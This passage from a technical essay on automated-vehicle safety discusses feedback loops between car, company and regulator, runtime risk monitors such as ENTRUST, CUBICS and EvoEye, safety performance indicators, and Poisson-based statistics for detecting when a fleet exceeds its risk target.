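The three levels come from a framework that a team at the University of York wrote in 2020. In *Safer Complex Systems*, McDermid, Burton and colleagues (2021) studied accidents and other failures in aviation, transport, healthcare and supply networks, looking for *systemic failures*. These arise from interactions between parts of a system or with its environment, and need not involve a broken part. At each level they listed causes of complexity, their consequences, the failures that could result, factors that make matters worse, and controls for use during design or operation. In one case, an outbreak of *E. coli* in Germany,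 contaminated beansprouts entered the food supply even though they had undergone the required tests. Enforcing the existing rules more strictly would not have helped, because the rules were out of date.

Burton and colleagues applied the framework to the Uber crash in Tempe and found contributing causes at every level. The state had to accommodate business as well as regulate it, and did not fully understand the risks. Under market pressure, Uber passed responsibility to a safety driver it had not adequately trained or supervised. On the road, the software and the driver both failed to respond to the pedestrian.

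An analyst can use the framework to sort the causes of a past accident or to identify what could cause future ones. Burton (2021), in *Automated driving and safety*, argued that developers could not realistically make a highly automated car safe enough before release and expect it to stay safe enough throughout its life. The 2023 model addresses this problem by turning the three levels into feedback loops and setting out what people at each level should observe and adjust.

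### An invented example: late braking in low sun

Imagine a company with 500 driverless cars. One autumn, some of them begin to brake half a second late for pedestrians who have a low sun behind them, though no car has hit anyone yet. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 7 metres in half a second.

The managing system in each car is the first line of defence. Its designers foresaw glare, so it slows the car whenever sunlight completely washes out the camera image. In these cases, the image is clear enough to pass that check, but its poor contrast still delays detection. The managing system does nothing because its model of risk does not include this problem.

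At the company, engineers review braking records every week. They predicted four late-braking events a week across the fleet, and last week they counted nine. If the events are independent and the true average is still four, the Poisson distribution gives a 2% chance of nine or more, so an engineer who checks every week would see such a count about once a year by chance. If they count nine again the next week, the chance of a two-week total that high is only about one in 600, but the cars will have spent another week braking late. The company can impose a temporary restriction at once, without waiting for the second count, and investigate while it is in force.

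The count could also fall even if nobody has fixed anything, for example during two cloudy weeks. Engineers should therefore divide the number of events by the hours driven in low sun rather than by total hours.

They find that in almost every event the sun was less than 10 degrees above the horizon. The safety case had assumed that the camera works equally well throughout the day, but they had done most of the testing around noon. The company takes a day to lower the cars' top speed to 30 km/h on sun-facing streets near sunrise and sunset. It spends several weeks testing in low sun. Two months later it releases retrained software with a revised safety case.

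The regulator must find out whether other companies have the same problem. Drawing on a British proposal, Burton and McDermid describe how a regulator could use the answer. If only one manufacturer exceeds the accepted accident rate, the regulator works with that manufacturer to close the gaps in its evidence. If every make is affected equally, the fault may lie in the technical rules, and the regulator should consider changing them. In the late-braking example, suppose three other companies report the same pattern, and the approval tests cover rain and darkness but not low sun. The regulator can warn every company within weeks, although adding a compulsory test for low sun may take years.

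This comparison works only if the companies count the same thing. If one records every delay over 0.3 seconds and another only those over 1 second, the first will look worse even if its cars are safer.

### How a fix changes what others must watch

The speed limit in the example reduces late braking partly because a slower car has more time to react. A fall in late braking therefore no longer shows that the camera problem is under control, and engineers need to measure directly the distance at which the cars detect pedestrians. They should also look for new hazards, such as impatient drivers overtaking the slow cars. If the company instead withdrew its cars at sunrise and sunset, late braking in low sun would disappear from the records. The company would have to collect the missing data in supervised test drives before it could lift the restriction.

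Suppose the engineers also set the managing system to slow the car when contrast is poor. Burton and McDermid list the frequency of such interventions among the things a company should monitor. If interventions rise from 100 to 300 a week while collisions stay level, the weather may have become sunnier, or the cameras may be deteriorating while the safeguard hides the effect. The second is the kind of hidden decay Rasmussen warned about. Burton and McDermid also require the company to assess each technical adaptation in the safety case, since the original argument may not hold for the adapted car.

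A new rule also has side effects. If the regulator introduces a test with the sun at 10 degrees on a dry road, manufacturers will make sure their cars pass it. The regulator then needs to monitor similar conditions that the test omits, such as glare from a wet road. Rasmussen often found that people adapted to a local safety improvement in ways that cancelled it out. He gives the example of anti-lock brakes, which widen a safety margin that drivers are likely to use up.

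### When controllers work against each other

A safety driver and a managing system may respond to the same pedestrian in incompatible ways. For example, the driver may steer around the person while the software brakes hard. Each may also leave the response to the other, as Uber's software and its safety driver did in Tempe.

The Boeing 737 MAX had the opposite problem. Its flight-control software, MCAS, kept acting when the pilots wanted it to stop, and they found it extremely hard to override. McDermid and colleagues describe this as an "authority mismatch". They add that the US aviation regulator's decision to let the aircraft keep flying after the first accident could count as a failure of regulatory control. With an effective outer loop, the regulator might have grounded the aircraft before the second accident.

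Burton and McDermid's remedy is to match the amount of self-adaptation to the quality of human supervision. They would therefore allow less self-adaptation in a supervised lane-keeping system than in a car with no driver.

This makes it important to know when supervision is good enough. Burton and McDermid say that a supervisor must understand the system's limits and the consequences of overriding it, and must have time to think. The supervisor also needs information that does not come from the system. For instance, if glare from the sun blinds a car's camera, a remote operator who watches the street through that camera can't see the street either. Supervisors must also be able to carry out the action, which is difficult if they rarely have to. Burton and McDermid suggest that companies or regulators require regular rehearsals, so the outer loops can help keep the inner one working.

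A weakness of this remedy is that supervision may get worse as the software improves, because people pay less attention to a machine that rarely goes wrong. Burton calls this tendency "automation complacency". A level of adaptation chosen for an alert driver may no longer be suitable once the driver is bored. Uber had assigned a human supervisor, but that did not guarantee effective supervision. A company that follows Burton and McDermid's advice should therefore measure how quickly its drivers respond, and adjust the machine if their responses slow down.

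The company's and the regulator's loops can also interfere with each other because they run at different speeds. If a regulator takes six months to analyse reports from cars with monthly software updates, its results will mix six versions of the software. The regulator could require a new approval for every update, but that would also delay urgent repairs. If it required none, a company could release a harmful update without an outside check.

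Another difficulty is that a company reviewing its own safety case, unlike a thermometer, has a stake in the result, because it may have to withdraw its cars if it finds a serious flaw. Leveson describes a similar pressure in engineering projects. Once a design is nearly finished, changes are so expensive that safety analysts often try to show that it is safe instead of looking for problems. She cites the inquiry into the 2006 loss of a British Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan, which made this criticism. Leveson proposes building safety in from the start and assessing each design decision as engineers make it. Burton and McDermid also want safety measures during design, but their company loop still relies on people being willing to find fault with a product already on sale. A regulator can rely less on this willingness by using sources that the company does not control, such as police crash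 reports. Burton and McDermid leave open how manufacturers, operators and authorities should divide responsibility.

### Limits and tests of the model

Burton and McDermid restrict their proposal to machine learning that performs specific tasks in a well-defined context, such as recognising pedestrians. They exclude *end-to-end* learning, in which a single system might turn camera images directly into steering commands, and artificial general intelligence. They also exclude machines that can change their own goals. In their view, nobody should use such machines for safety-related tasks in open environments, because engineers would have to show both that the changing goals remained appropriate and that the machine pursued them safely.

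Even within these limits, a loop may react too slowly. Complex systems can reach *tipping points*, where a small change sets off a large and sudden one. Burton and McDermid warn that simple health monitoring may not catch these in time, and call for more research on early signs of risk and how to choose a response.

In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, a paper for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) analyse why safety arguments for autonomous AI systems remain uncertain. They propose several extensions to conventional methods and suggest combining them in one framework, which they say "may go some way" to closing the gap with conventional safety-critical systems.

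Neither paper reports a test of the whole three-level model. In 2023, Burton and McDermid knew of no public data on even the company-level loop in the car industry. Their nearest example came from healthcare, where a researcher used a *Bayesian network* (a model of how causes change the probabilities of their effects) to find where the causes of harm in practice differed from those in the hazard analysis.

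People have tried out the older York framework, but these trials could not show whether it prevents accidents. In a foreword to the 2021 report, Judith Hackitt, who chaired the programme behind the report, wrote that participants from 20 countries at two workshops had found the framework broadly helpful. The University of York (2021) reports that its researchers and the consultancy Egis then applied the framework to aviation safety.

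## How does a running system judge its own risk?

A company may take days to notice a new danger, and a regulator may take months. In the last seconds before a crash, only the machine's managing system or a human supervisor can respond. The managing system therefore has to estimate the current danger, using anything from a simple speed check to a statistical model of the whole street.

### Simple checks and a way to stop

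The simplest monitors compare current conditions with the ODD. The ODD of BMW's traffic-jam system, for example, excludes rain, roadworks and speeds above 60 km/h. A monitor can read the speed directly, detect rain with a windscreen sensor and look up roadworks on a map. Burton and McDermid report that the UN requires automated vehicles to recognise the boundary of their ODD. A map shows roadworks well in advance, but rain may start without warning, so the car can be outside its ODD before any monitor reacts.

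A *plausibility check* looks for outputs that cannot be right. If the perception software places a lorry 15 metres further along the road than it did a tenth of a second earlier, the lorry would have to be travelling at 540 km/h, so at least one of the two positions is wrong. Such a check might have raised an alarm in Tempe, where Uber's software kept reclassifying the same pedestrian.

Other monitors look for unfamiliar inputs. One, SelfOracle, uses a neural network that compresses each camera image and then rebuilds it. Engineers train the network on ordinary driving, so it rebuilds a normal street well and a flooded one badly. A large difference between the original and the rebuilt image suggests that the driving software may not have been trained on such scenes either. But unfamiliarity is an imperfect sign of danger, because a car may pass a carnival float without trouble and then crash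 during an ordinary lane change.

An alarm is useful only if the car has something safe to do next. A *minimal-risk manoeuvre* brings the car into a state where it endangers people as little as possible, such as standing on the hard shoulder. Some systems ask the driver to take over instead. *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (Schneider, Reich and colleagues, 2024) notes that this fallback is often doubted, because drivers may need more time to regain awareness than the car's sensors can look ahead. If a driver needs ten seconds, a car at 100 km/h travels about 280 metres in that time.

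A monitor can also correct single commands without ending the journey. Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties*, place one between a faulty cruise control and the car. It must keep the car more than 10 metres behind the vehicle in front. The monitor contains a model with a few driving modes, equations for how speed and distance change in each, and limits on when the car may use them. It permits acceleration, for instance, only if the gap is at least 100 metres. In their example, the car starts 95 metres behind a vehicle that is moving slightly faster:

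- At 1 second, the cruise control orders acceleration. The monitor holds the order back until 1.29 seconds, when the gap reaches 100 metres.
- At 5.22 seconds, the car has become the faster of the two and the gap has shrunk to 100 metres again. No new order has arrived, so the monitor inserts one to hold the speed.
- At 9 seconds, the cruise control orders more acceleration. The gap is 79 metres and the monitor blocks the order.
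- At 10.67 seconds, the monitor inserts an order to slow down.

Without the monitor, the gap would have fallen below 10 metres. In the example, the vehicle in front is assumed to keep a constant speed, so the result does not show the effect of that vehicle braking hard. The monitor is also very cautious, since it forbids acceleration at 79 metres to keep the gap at 10 metres or more.

### From the worst case to the current risk

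Fixed margins have to be wide enough for the worst case, which makes a car slow and hesitant the rest of the time. Mario Trapp, Daniel Schneider and Gereon Weiss proposed *dynamic safety management* as an alternative in 2018. In the version that Schneider and colleagues describe, the car uses the analysis step of the MAPE-K loop to assess both the risk in its surroundings and its own current abilities, such as how far its sensors reach and how well it can brake. It then plans the most useful behaviour that is still safe.

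The usual measures of risk come from physics. *Time to collision* is the distance to another vehicle divided by the closing speed, so a gap of 30 metres closing at 10 metres per second gives 3 seconds. *Responsibility-sensitive safety* (RSS) sets minimum distances from assumptions about reaction times and braking. Schneider and colleagues consider such measures insufficient because they don't account for what people are likely to do. A car can't measure the speed of a child hidden behind a parked van, but a careful driver near a school slows down in case a child runs out.

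Reich and Trapp (2020), in *SINADRA*, tried to enable cars to judge their own risk. Before release, engineers build a Bayesian network for a particular operational design domain (the conditions in which the car is designed to drive), and the car enters its observations into the network as it drives. *Towards a Software Component to Perform Situation-Aware Dynamic Risk Assessment* (2021) contrasts this with earlier techniques, which typically predicted other people's behaviour from their motion.

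A small example with invented numbers shows the principle. A car is about to pass a row of parked vehicles. On 5% of such occasions there are children close to the road. The car's camera finds a stopped school bus on 40% of the occasions with children and on 1% of those without. If it finds a bus, the probability that children are close is

(0.05 × 0.40) / (0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 68%.

If it finds none, the probability is about 3%. Suppose a child runs out on 20 of every million passes when children are close, and on 0.1 per million otherwise. The car would then hit the child half the time at 50 km/h, one time in ten at 30 km/h and one time in a hundred at 20 km/h. Multiplying these figures gives the expected number of collisions per million passes:

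| Speed | No bus | Bus |
|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 0.36 | 6.8 |
| 30 km/h | 0.07 | 1.4 |
| 20 km/h | 0.007 | 0.14 |

If the engineers accept at most 0.5 collisions per million passes, the car may drive at 50 km/h when there is no bus but must slow to 20 km/h when there is one. If they had to set a single speed for every street, it would have to be 20 km/h. The permitted speed also depends on the car's own abilities. If a wet road raises the chance of hitting the child at 50 km/h from 50% to 80%, the risk without a bus rises to 0.57 collisions per million passes, and the car has to slow down even when there is no bus.

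The result is only as accurate as the observations. If the camera misses the bus, the car continues at 50 km/h with a calculated risk of 0.36, while the real risk is almost 14 times the limit.

*ReSonAte* (2021) tests a related method based on *bow-tie diagrams*, which show how threats can lead to a hazard, how the hazard can lead to harm, and which safeguards stand in between. The method uses simulations to measure how driving conditions change the effectiveness of the safeguards, and the car uses the results to update its estimate of collision risk as it drives. In the CARLA driving simulator, the estimates correlated strongly with collisions, which shows that the method can distinguish more dangerous situations from less dangerous ones. A car that compares its risk with a fixed limit also needs estimates of the right size. The correlation does not establish this, since a model that put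 every risk at a tenth of its true value would correlate just as well.

### ENTRUST: checking every option

After calculating a risk, the managing system must choose a response. *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues, 2017) presents ENTRUST, a method for showing that the system chooses correctly. ENTRUST relies on *model checking*, in which a program explores every state a model can reach and tests whether a given property always holds.

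Before deployment, engineers model the four MAPE steps by filling in templates. The model checker UPPAAL then checks nine general properties, for example that the managing system never gets stuck and that it eventually produces a plan whenever the system violates its requirements. Each check typically took several minutes and never more than 12. The managing system runs the checked models directly, which avoids the errors that translating them into code could introduce. Calinescu and colleagues extensively tested the software that runs the models, but did not prove it correct.

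Their main example is a simulated underwater vehicle that collects ocean data with three sensors. It has four requirements:

1. Take at least 20 accurate measurements every 10 metres.
2. Use no more than 120 joules on the sensors every 10 metres.
3. Among the configurations that satisfy both, choose the one with the lowest cost, where cost is the energy used plus 200 divided by the speed.
4. Stop if no suitable configuration turns up within 2 seconds of a change in a sensor's measurement rate.

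Engineers can verify the stopping rule in advance. The other requirements depend on how the sensors are performing, so the vehicle has to check them in use. It does this with *probabilistic model checking*, which calculates probabilities and expected amounts. The model of each sensor is a *Markov chain*, a set of states with a rate or probability for each move between them. For a sensor that takes *r* measurements a second, of which a fraction *p* are accurate, the expected number of accurate measurements over 10 metres at speed *v* is

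10 · r · p / v.

Suppose the vehicle is travelling at 2.8 m/s with sensors 2 and 3 switched on, and sensor 3 drops from four measurements a second to one. In the roughly 3.6 seconds the vehicle takes to cover 10 metres, the two sensors now make about 18 measurements, only 13 of them accurate. The managing system enters the new rate into its model and tests 147 configurations (21 speeds for each of 7 combinations of sensors). It discards those that break the measurement or energy requirement and picks the one that minimises its objective function, which uses sensors 1 and 2 at 3.2 m/s. It then switches sensor 1 on, switches sensor 3 off and changes the speed, in that order.

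Over 2,100 seconds of simulated time, Calinescu and colleagues disturbed the vehicle in three ways and compared it with one that kept its original settings:

| Disturbance | Accurate measurements per 10 m with fixed settings | Response of the adaptive vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor 3 slows down | 13 | Sensors 1 and 2 at 3.2 m/s |
| Sensor 2 slows down | 15 | Sensors 1 and 3 at 3.1 m/s |
| Both slow down | 7 | Sensor 1 alone at 2.1 m/s |

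They also ran 30 trials for each of four vehicle sizes, with randomly chosen energy figures and cost weights. In every trial, the vehicle found a suitable configuration if one existed and stopped if none did.

The second case study is a currency-trading system that combines six online services, each with two possible providers, which gives 64 configurations. At least 90% of its runs must succeed, and the services must respond within 5 seconds in total. When the reliability of one market-data provider fell from 97.6% to 90%, the system switched to a more expensive provider that was 99.5% reliable. If it finds no suitable configuration within 2 seconds, it places no order, to avoid trading on stale data.

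Both systems also update their own safety cases. Before release, engineers prepare an argument that contains the proof of the fail-safe rule and leaves gaps for the results on the other requirements. Each time the managing system changes the configuration, it fills the gaps with the calculations that justified its choice. It stores every version, so an auditor can later see why the vehicle was using sensor 1 at a given moment. A human operator can also use the argument to decide whether to approve a major change.

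Checking all the configurations took less than 1.5 seconds for the underwater vehicle and 2 seconds for the trading system. The time grows exponentially with the size of the system, and Calinescu and colleagues consider this version of ENTRUST suitable for up to hundreds of configurations. A car at 50 km/h travels 28 metres in 2 seconds, so ENTRUST could help it choose a sensor setting but would be too slow to help it swerve around a cyclist. Stopping is also a much safer fallback for an underwater vehicle than for a car in the fast lane of a motorway.

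Calinescu and colleagues assume in their proofs that the managed system and its requirements are correct. The vehicle's monitor responds only to changes in the measurement rates. If a sensor kept taking four measurements a second but they were all wrong, the vehicle would carry on and record in its safety case that it was meeting its requirements.

### CUBICS: a separate record for each situation

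A model of current risk also needs to include how often the car's components fail, and for a neural network this depends heavily on the conditions. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, divide the ODD into situations, such as rain at night, and keep a separate record for each. If a component has succeeded *r* times and failed *s* times in a situation, then

estimated success rate = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2).

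The formula in effect adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so a few results cannot produce an estimate of 0% or 100%. In the data, for example, a truck appeared on a foggy night only once, and the detector missed it. This gives an estimated success rate of 33%, with an uncertainty of 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the situation is uncertain, the car splits each result among the possible situations according to their probabilities. With an 80% probability of rain, a failure adds 0.8 to the failure count for rain and 0.2 to the failure count for dry weather.

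Herd and colleagues first simulated 5,000 operating cycles with known failure rates in eight situations, and the estimates approached the true values. They then tested a trained object detector on labelled photographs from a large American driving dataset. The results for detecting people were:

| Conditions | Detected | Missed | Estimated success rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All photographs | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
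| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

The overall figure of 65% looks precise but doesn't show the poor result in fog. Herd and colleagues treat fog at dawn or dusk mainly as a gap in the data that calls for more testing or a restriction on where the car may drive, but their figures support the stronger conclusion that the detector performs poorly in those conditions. If the 22 results are independent, the researchers' model gives a 95% probability that the true rate lies between about 10% and 44%, well below the rate in clear daylight. However, some of the 22 people may have appeared in the same photograph, which would weaken this evidence. The detector's success rates also count a distant, half-hidden person the same as one directly in front of the car.

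A car could use these rates in a calculation like the one with the school bus, replacing a fixed chance of detection with the chance under current conditions. But the photographs came with labels showing where the people were. Without such labels, a car on the road needs another way to find out whom it missed, such as a second sensor or later human review.

The method has other limits. Ten conditions with three values each would create 59,049 situations, most of them with hardly any data. Old results count as much as new ones, so a detector that has become worse can keep a good record for a long time. When Herd and colleagues deliberately filed clear-weather results under fog, the estimate for fog became too optimistic. The method also has no record for a situation missing from its list.

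### EvoEye: training a monitor on its own mistakes

A monitor can try to predict a crash from the behaviour of the whole driving system instead of measuring one component. In *EvoEye*, Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026) trained a small neural network to do this for Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. At each time step, or *frame*, the network receives the objects Apollo has detected, their predicted paths, Apollo's own planned path and its steering, throttle and braking commands. It uses the last ten frames to estimate the risk of a collision within 3 seconds. Each estimate takes about 6 milliseconds, while Apollo issues new commands every 50 to 100 milliseconds.

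The researchers then looked for the monitor's mistakes. A search program ran new simulated drives, scored each by how wrong the monitor's predictions were, and focused on drives similar to those with large errors. It also tried different kinds of drives to avoid repeatedly finding the same weakness. The researchers retrained the monitor after every ten drives and repeated this five times.

They tested it in CARLA on two types of traffic: a motorway where other vehicles cut in, and a junction where the car has to cross the paths of turning vehicles. To compare the monitors fairly, they set each to raise false alarms on about 5% of safe frames. The table gives the share of dangerous frames that each monitor detected:

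| Monitor | Motorway | Junction |
|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | 23% | 22% |
| RSS safe distances | 32% | 27% |
| SelfOracle (unfamiliar images) | 31% | 53% |
| EvoEye before refinement | 47% | 76% |
| EvoEye after refinement | 54% | 78% |

Most of the improvement over the simpler monitors came from the original network. Refinement helped more in the difficult cases. In motorway crashes that the original monitor had missed under a stricter setting, the share of dangerous frames detected rose from 25% to 40%. But the targeted search may have contributed little to the overall result. Retraining on randomly chosen drives already raised the motorway figure to 51%, and the original monitor's score had a standard deviation of 8 percentage points between training runs.

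Even a 5% false alarm rate is high, because at ten frames a second it would mean one false alarm every two seconds on average. Requiring several warnings in a row removes many false alarms but also delays or suppresses real ones. When Cheng and colleagues allowed false alarms on only 1% of safe frames and required three consecutive warnings, the unrefined monitor detected 83% of the junction crashes but only 33% of the motorway crashes.

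The simulation also made crashes far more common than in real traffic. A quarter of the motorway test drives and half of those at the junction ended in a collision. Suppose one frame in a million on real roads falls within 3 seconds of a crash. A monitor that detected every such frame and wrongly flagged 1% of the others would still raise about 10,000 false alarms for each correct one, and braking at every alarm would be hazardous.

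The tests also did not show that the monitor prevents crashes, because it only predicted them and the car did not respond. Cheng and colleagues say that 3 seconds may not be enough time to intervene, and that real sensors and road users may differ from simulated ones. The search also covers only the kinds of situation that the researchers specified, so it can vary the speeds and positions of six vehicles on a motorway but cannot add a pedestrian pushing a bicycle.

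Cheng and colleagues refine their monitor, which they call "self-evolving", in simulation and then freeze it before deployment, much as carmakers do with driving software. The monitor therefore does not learn on the road.

### Can a monitor notice what its designers missed?

Burton and McDermid raise an objection that applies to all these monitors. If engineers can specify when a car should adapt, they could build the response into its driving software. Burton and McDermid do not conclude that engineers should give up managing systems, because a car without one would be robust against well-understood situations but not resilient against unforeseen ones. There are three main replies to this objection.

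One reply is to give the monitor a different model. EvoEye gives this reply some support, because its network learned from outcomes which conditions precede a crash, without anyone having written them down. Cheng and colleagues also trained a version that received only Apollo's planned path and control commands, with no direct data about other traffic. Given a randomly chosen dangerous frame and a randomly chosen safe one, it rated the dangerous frame higher 85% of the time on the motorway and 94% at the junction. The driving system's reactions apparently contain signs of trouble that the system does not use. But its developers could train the driving software on the same crashes, and the objection would then apply again. A different model helps with the errors that remain after such training, as long as the engineers can recognise a bad outcome.

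Another option is to give the monitor its own sensors. In the EvoEye tests, the time-to-collision and safe-distance monitors used the vehicle positions that Apollo detected, so they missed any vehicle that Apollo missed. A separate radar could remove this dependence, unless rain or dirt disables it and Apollo's sensors at the same time. Separate sensors are a good safeguard against perception failures, but more accurate measurements do not help if the monitor and the driving system interpret them by the same mistaken rule.

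The most convincing reply is that the monitor has a simpler task than the software it supervises. Like the water heater's cut-off, the cruise-control monitor needs only a few measurements and a limit, so engineers can check it far more thoroughly. That is a reason to keep it separate even though its designers know exactly when it should act. Schneider and colleagues suggest using a simple monitor like this as the last line of defence and adding more sophisticated monitors around it, which should ideally work so well that the simple one never has to act. A simple monitor can check the distance to the vehicle in front, but it cannot predict whether someone at the kerb is about to cross.

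Burton and McDermid doubt that a managing system can escape the semantic gap in something as complex as a car, and the evidence so far fits their view. These monitors can detect dangers that engineers have defined, sometimes without identifying the causes, but cannot detect that a definition is wrong. For example, if a car's engineers had overlooked the red X that marks a closed lane on a British smart motorway, the car could drive down that lane at a steady speed, with a clear view and plenty of space around it. None of the monitors would be triggered until the car came upon whatever had closed the lane.

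## Which observations should trigger a change?

If a car drives down a closed lane without setting off any of its monitors, somebody outside the car has to notice. The company has to decide in advance what to record across its fleet and how much each quantity may differ from its predicted level before engineers act.

### Early signs and counts of harm

*Lagging indicators* count harm that has already happened, such as collisions and injuries. They are hard to dispute, but they change only after somebody has crashed. *Leading indicators* are signs that appear before harm, such as a rise in the number of pedestrians that one of a car's sensors fails to detect. They supply much more data, and sooner, but they are useful only if they are connected with harm. TRL, a British transport research organisation, recommends using both. Its report *In use monitoring of AVs Outcome reporting* argues that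 a single measure based on traffic safety statistics is not enough.

Leading and lagging indicators overlap. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, count interventions by human drivers as lagging, along with accidents. Burton and McDermid treat a rise in interventions as a possible sign of growing risk. Both descriptions make sense because an intervention comes after the software's mistake but before any collision.

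Burton and McDermid sort the indicators that a company should watch into four classes:

- *The environment*: which events the cars meet and how often, such as encounters with electric scooters.
- *Interactions between people and the machine*: for example, how often remote operators step in.
- *The machine and its behaviour*: the health of its components, how often its managing system intervenes, and how often its neural networks receive inputs unlike their training data.
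- *The safety case*: whether each claim and its evidence are still within stated tolerances. If a claim assumes that one radar in 1,000 fails each year and the workshops replace five, engineers should review the claim.

Engineers may discover some leading indicators only after something goes wrong, by studying how the system behaved beforehand. They then need to test these indicators on new data, because the same behaviour may also have occurred on many journeys that ended safely.

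### Tying a measurement to a claim

UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, requires *safety performance indicators* (SPIs). According to *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024), SPIs are meant to link the safety case to information from operation, so that developers can detect safety measures that do not work as planned.

*A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) defines an SPI as a measured quantity with a threshold, linked to a claim in the safety case. "Camera 1 misses 1% of objects" is not an SPI because it gives no limit on how many objects the camera may miss, given the car's other sensors. Smoothness in corners can be an SPI only if a claim in the safety case depends on it. The quantity can also come from outside driving, such as the number of maintenance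 mistakes per thousand repairs.

When an SPI crosses its threshold, the claim it monitors is false and engineers have to revise the safety case, though the individual car may not need to do anything. Koopman and Kane give the example of a budget of one incident of a certain type per 100 million km. A single incident may be the one the budget allows, so the company has to look at the record of the whole fleet.

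Indicators attached to the smaller claims within a safety case can give early warning. Koopman (2021) divides the claim that a car avoids pedestrians into claims that it detects them, manoeuvres around those it detects, and stops if it cannot manoeuvre. The detection claim can fail many times before the car hits anyone, because most undetected pedestrians are not in its path.

Herd and Heinemann work through an SPI for software that detects traffic cones at motorway roadworks. In tests before deployment, the software found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a detection rate of 95.7%. The SPI has four parts, shown here with invented values for the distance and the threshold:

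- *Claim*: the software detects cones reliably enough for its task.
- *Quantity*: the share of cones within 50 metres that the software misses in a single camera frame.
- *Threshold*: 20%.
- *Response*: confidence in the claim drops immediately after a violation and recovers gradually while there are none.

The company still has to decide what to do when confidence is low. For instance, it could switch the function off near roadworks until engineers find the cause.

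Software that works exactly as well as it did in testing can still violate the SPI often if the threshold applies to single frames. Suppose ten cones are within range and the software misses each with a probability of 4.3%, independently of the others. It will then miss three or more in about 0.8% of frames, which at ten frames a second means a violation about every 13 seconds. A limit on the share of bad frames over a whole day would be more informative. Herd and Heinemann count violations over a window of frames, but they tested the method in a simulator, where the position of every cone is known, as it would not be on the road.

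### How long does it take to notice?

Burton and McDermid mention a target, which they attribute to bodies such as the EU, of one hazardous event in ten million hours. A fleet of 4,000 cars that each drive 10 hours a day would drive 14.6 million hours a year, so if it exactly met the target it would average about 1.5 hazardous events a year. If the true rate were higher, how soon would the company notice?

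The test-distance calculation used the Poisson distribution to ask how far a car must drive to show that it is safe. The same distribution gives the time a bad fleet needs to reveal itself. In 12 weeks, the cars drive 3.36 million hours, and at the target rate the expected number of events is 0.336. The probability of two or more is

1 − e^(−0.336) × (1 + 0.336) ≈ 4.5%.

If the company raises the alarm at two events, it therefore has less than a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the true rate is ten times the target, the expected number is 3.36 and the chance of at least two events is 85%. A tenfold excess thus shows up within about three months. A doubling takes much longer:

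| True rate | Period | Events expected at target | Alarm at | Chance of false alarm | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times target | 12 weeks | 0.34 | 2 events | 4.5% | 85% |
| Twice target | 6¼ years | 9.1 | 15 events | 4.6% | 81% |

If the fleet's rate of hazardous events rose to twice the target, the fleet would have had about nine more events than expected at the target rate by the time the company could expect to detect the doubling. After one year, the company would have to set its alarm threshold at five events to keep false alarms below 5%, and a fleet with twice the target rate has only a 17% chance of reaching five. With a fleet ten times as large, the company could detect a doubling in under eight months.

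As with the late braking in low sun, a company can act before it has statistical proof. In the first 12 weeks, a fleet that meets the target has a 29% chance of at least one event, and a fleet with ten times the target rate has a 97% chance. One event is therefore weak evidence for withdrawing the cars but a good reason to investigate. The investigation may justify a change without further events. If a car drove under a red X because its software didn't include the sign's meaning, every car in the fleet has the same fault, and the company should act at once.

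### Checking again and again

The 5% chance of a false alarm applies to a single check. If the company repeats the 12-week check with new data for six years, it makes 26 checks, and a fleet that meets the target has a roughly 70% chance (1 − 0.955²⁶) of at least one false alarm. Requiring four events in 12 weeks instead of two would reduce that six-year chance to about 1%, but each check would then have only a 43% chance of detecting an event rate ten times the target.

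*The Statistical Compass* (2026) explains that when analysts check the same claim several times, they should control the probability of crossing any of the limits over the whole monitoring plan, which they can do by choosing all the limits together before they start. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes more flexible methods, which remain valid however often analysts check the data and whenever they stop.

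One such method compares how well two explanations fit the record. If the fleet has had *N* events and the target rate predicts *m*, then

10^N × e^(−9m)

is the probability of that record at ten times the target rate, divided by its probability at the target rate. The company raises the alarm if this ratio ever reaches 20. For a fleet that meets the target, the chance of this ever happening is at most one in 20, even if the company checks every day forever. With 4,000 cars, the rule triggers an alarm if the second event comes within 6 weeks of the start, the third within 15 or the fourth within 24.

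A good early record makes this rule slow to respond later. After two years without an event, the alarm would go off only after 13 events in quick succession. The company should therefore restart the calculation when it releases new driving software, although each restart brings another chance of a false alarm.

### Learning from near misses

Serious events are so rare that researchers have looked for ways to learn from near misses. *Extreme value theory* is a branch of statistics that uses the largest values on record to estimate how often even larger ones will occur. Engineers use it, for example, to decide how high to build a sea wall.

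Åsljung (2022), in *On Statistical Methods for Safety Validation of Automated Vehicles*, a Swedish doctoral thesis, applies it to driving. The method has four steps:

1. Choose a measure of how close each situation came to a collision. One is the *brake threat number*, the braking a car needs to avoid a collision divided by the braking it is capable of. Above 1, braking alone can no longer prevent the collision.
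2. Keep only the peaks above a high threshold *u*, such as 0.5.
3. Fit a curve called the generalised Pareto distribution to those peaks. According to this curve, the probability that a peak above *u* also exceeds a higher value *x* is (1 + ξ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ), where σ describes the spread of the peaks and ξ the shape of the tail.
4. Use the curve to estimate how often the number will exceed 1, even if it never has.

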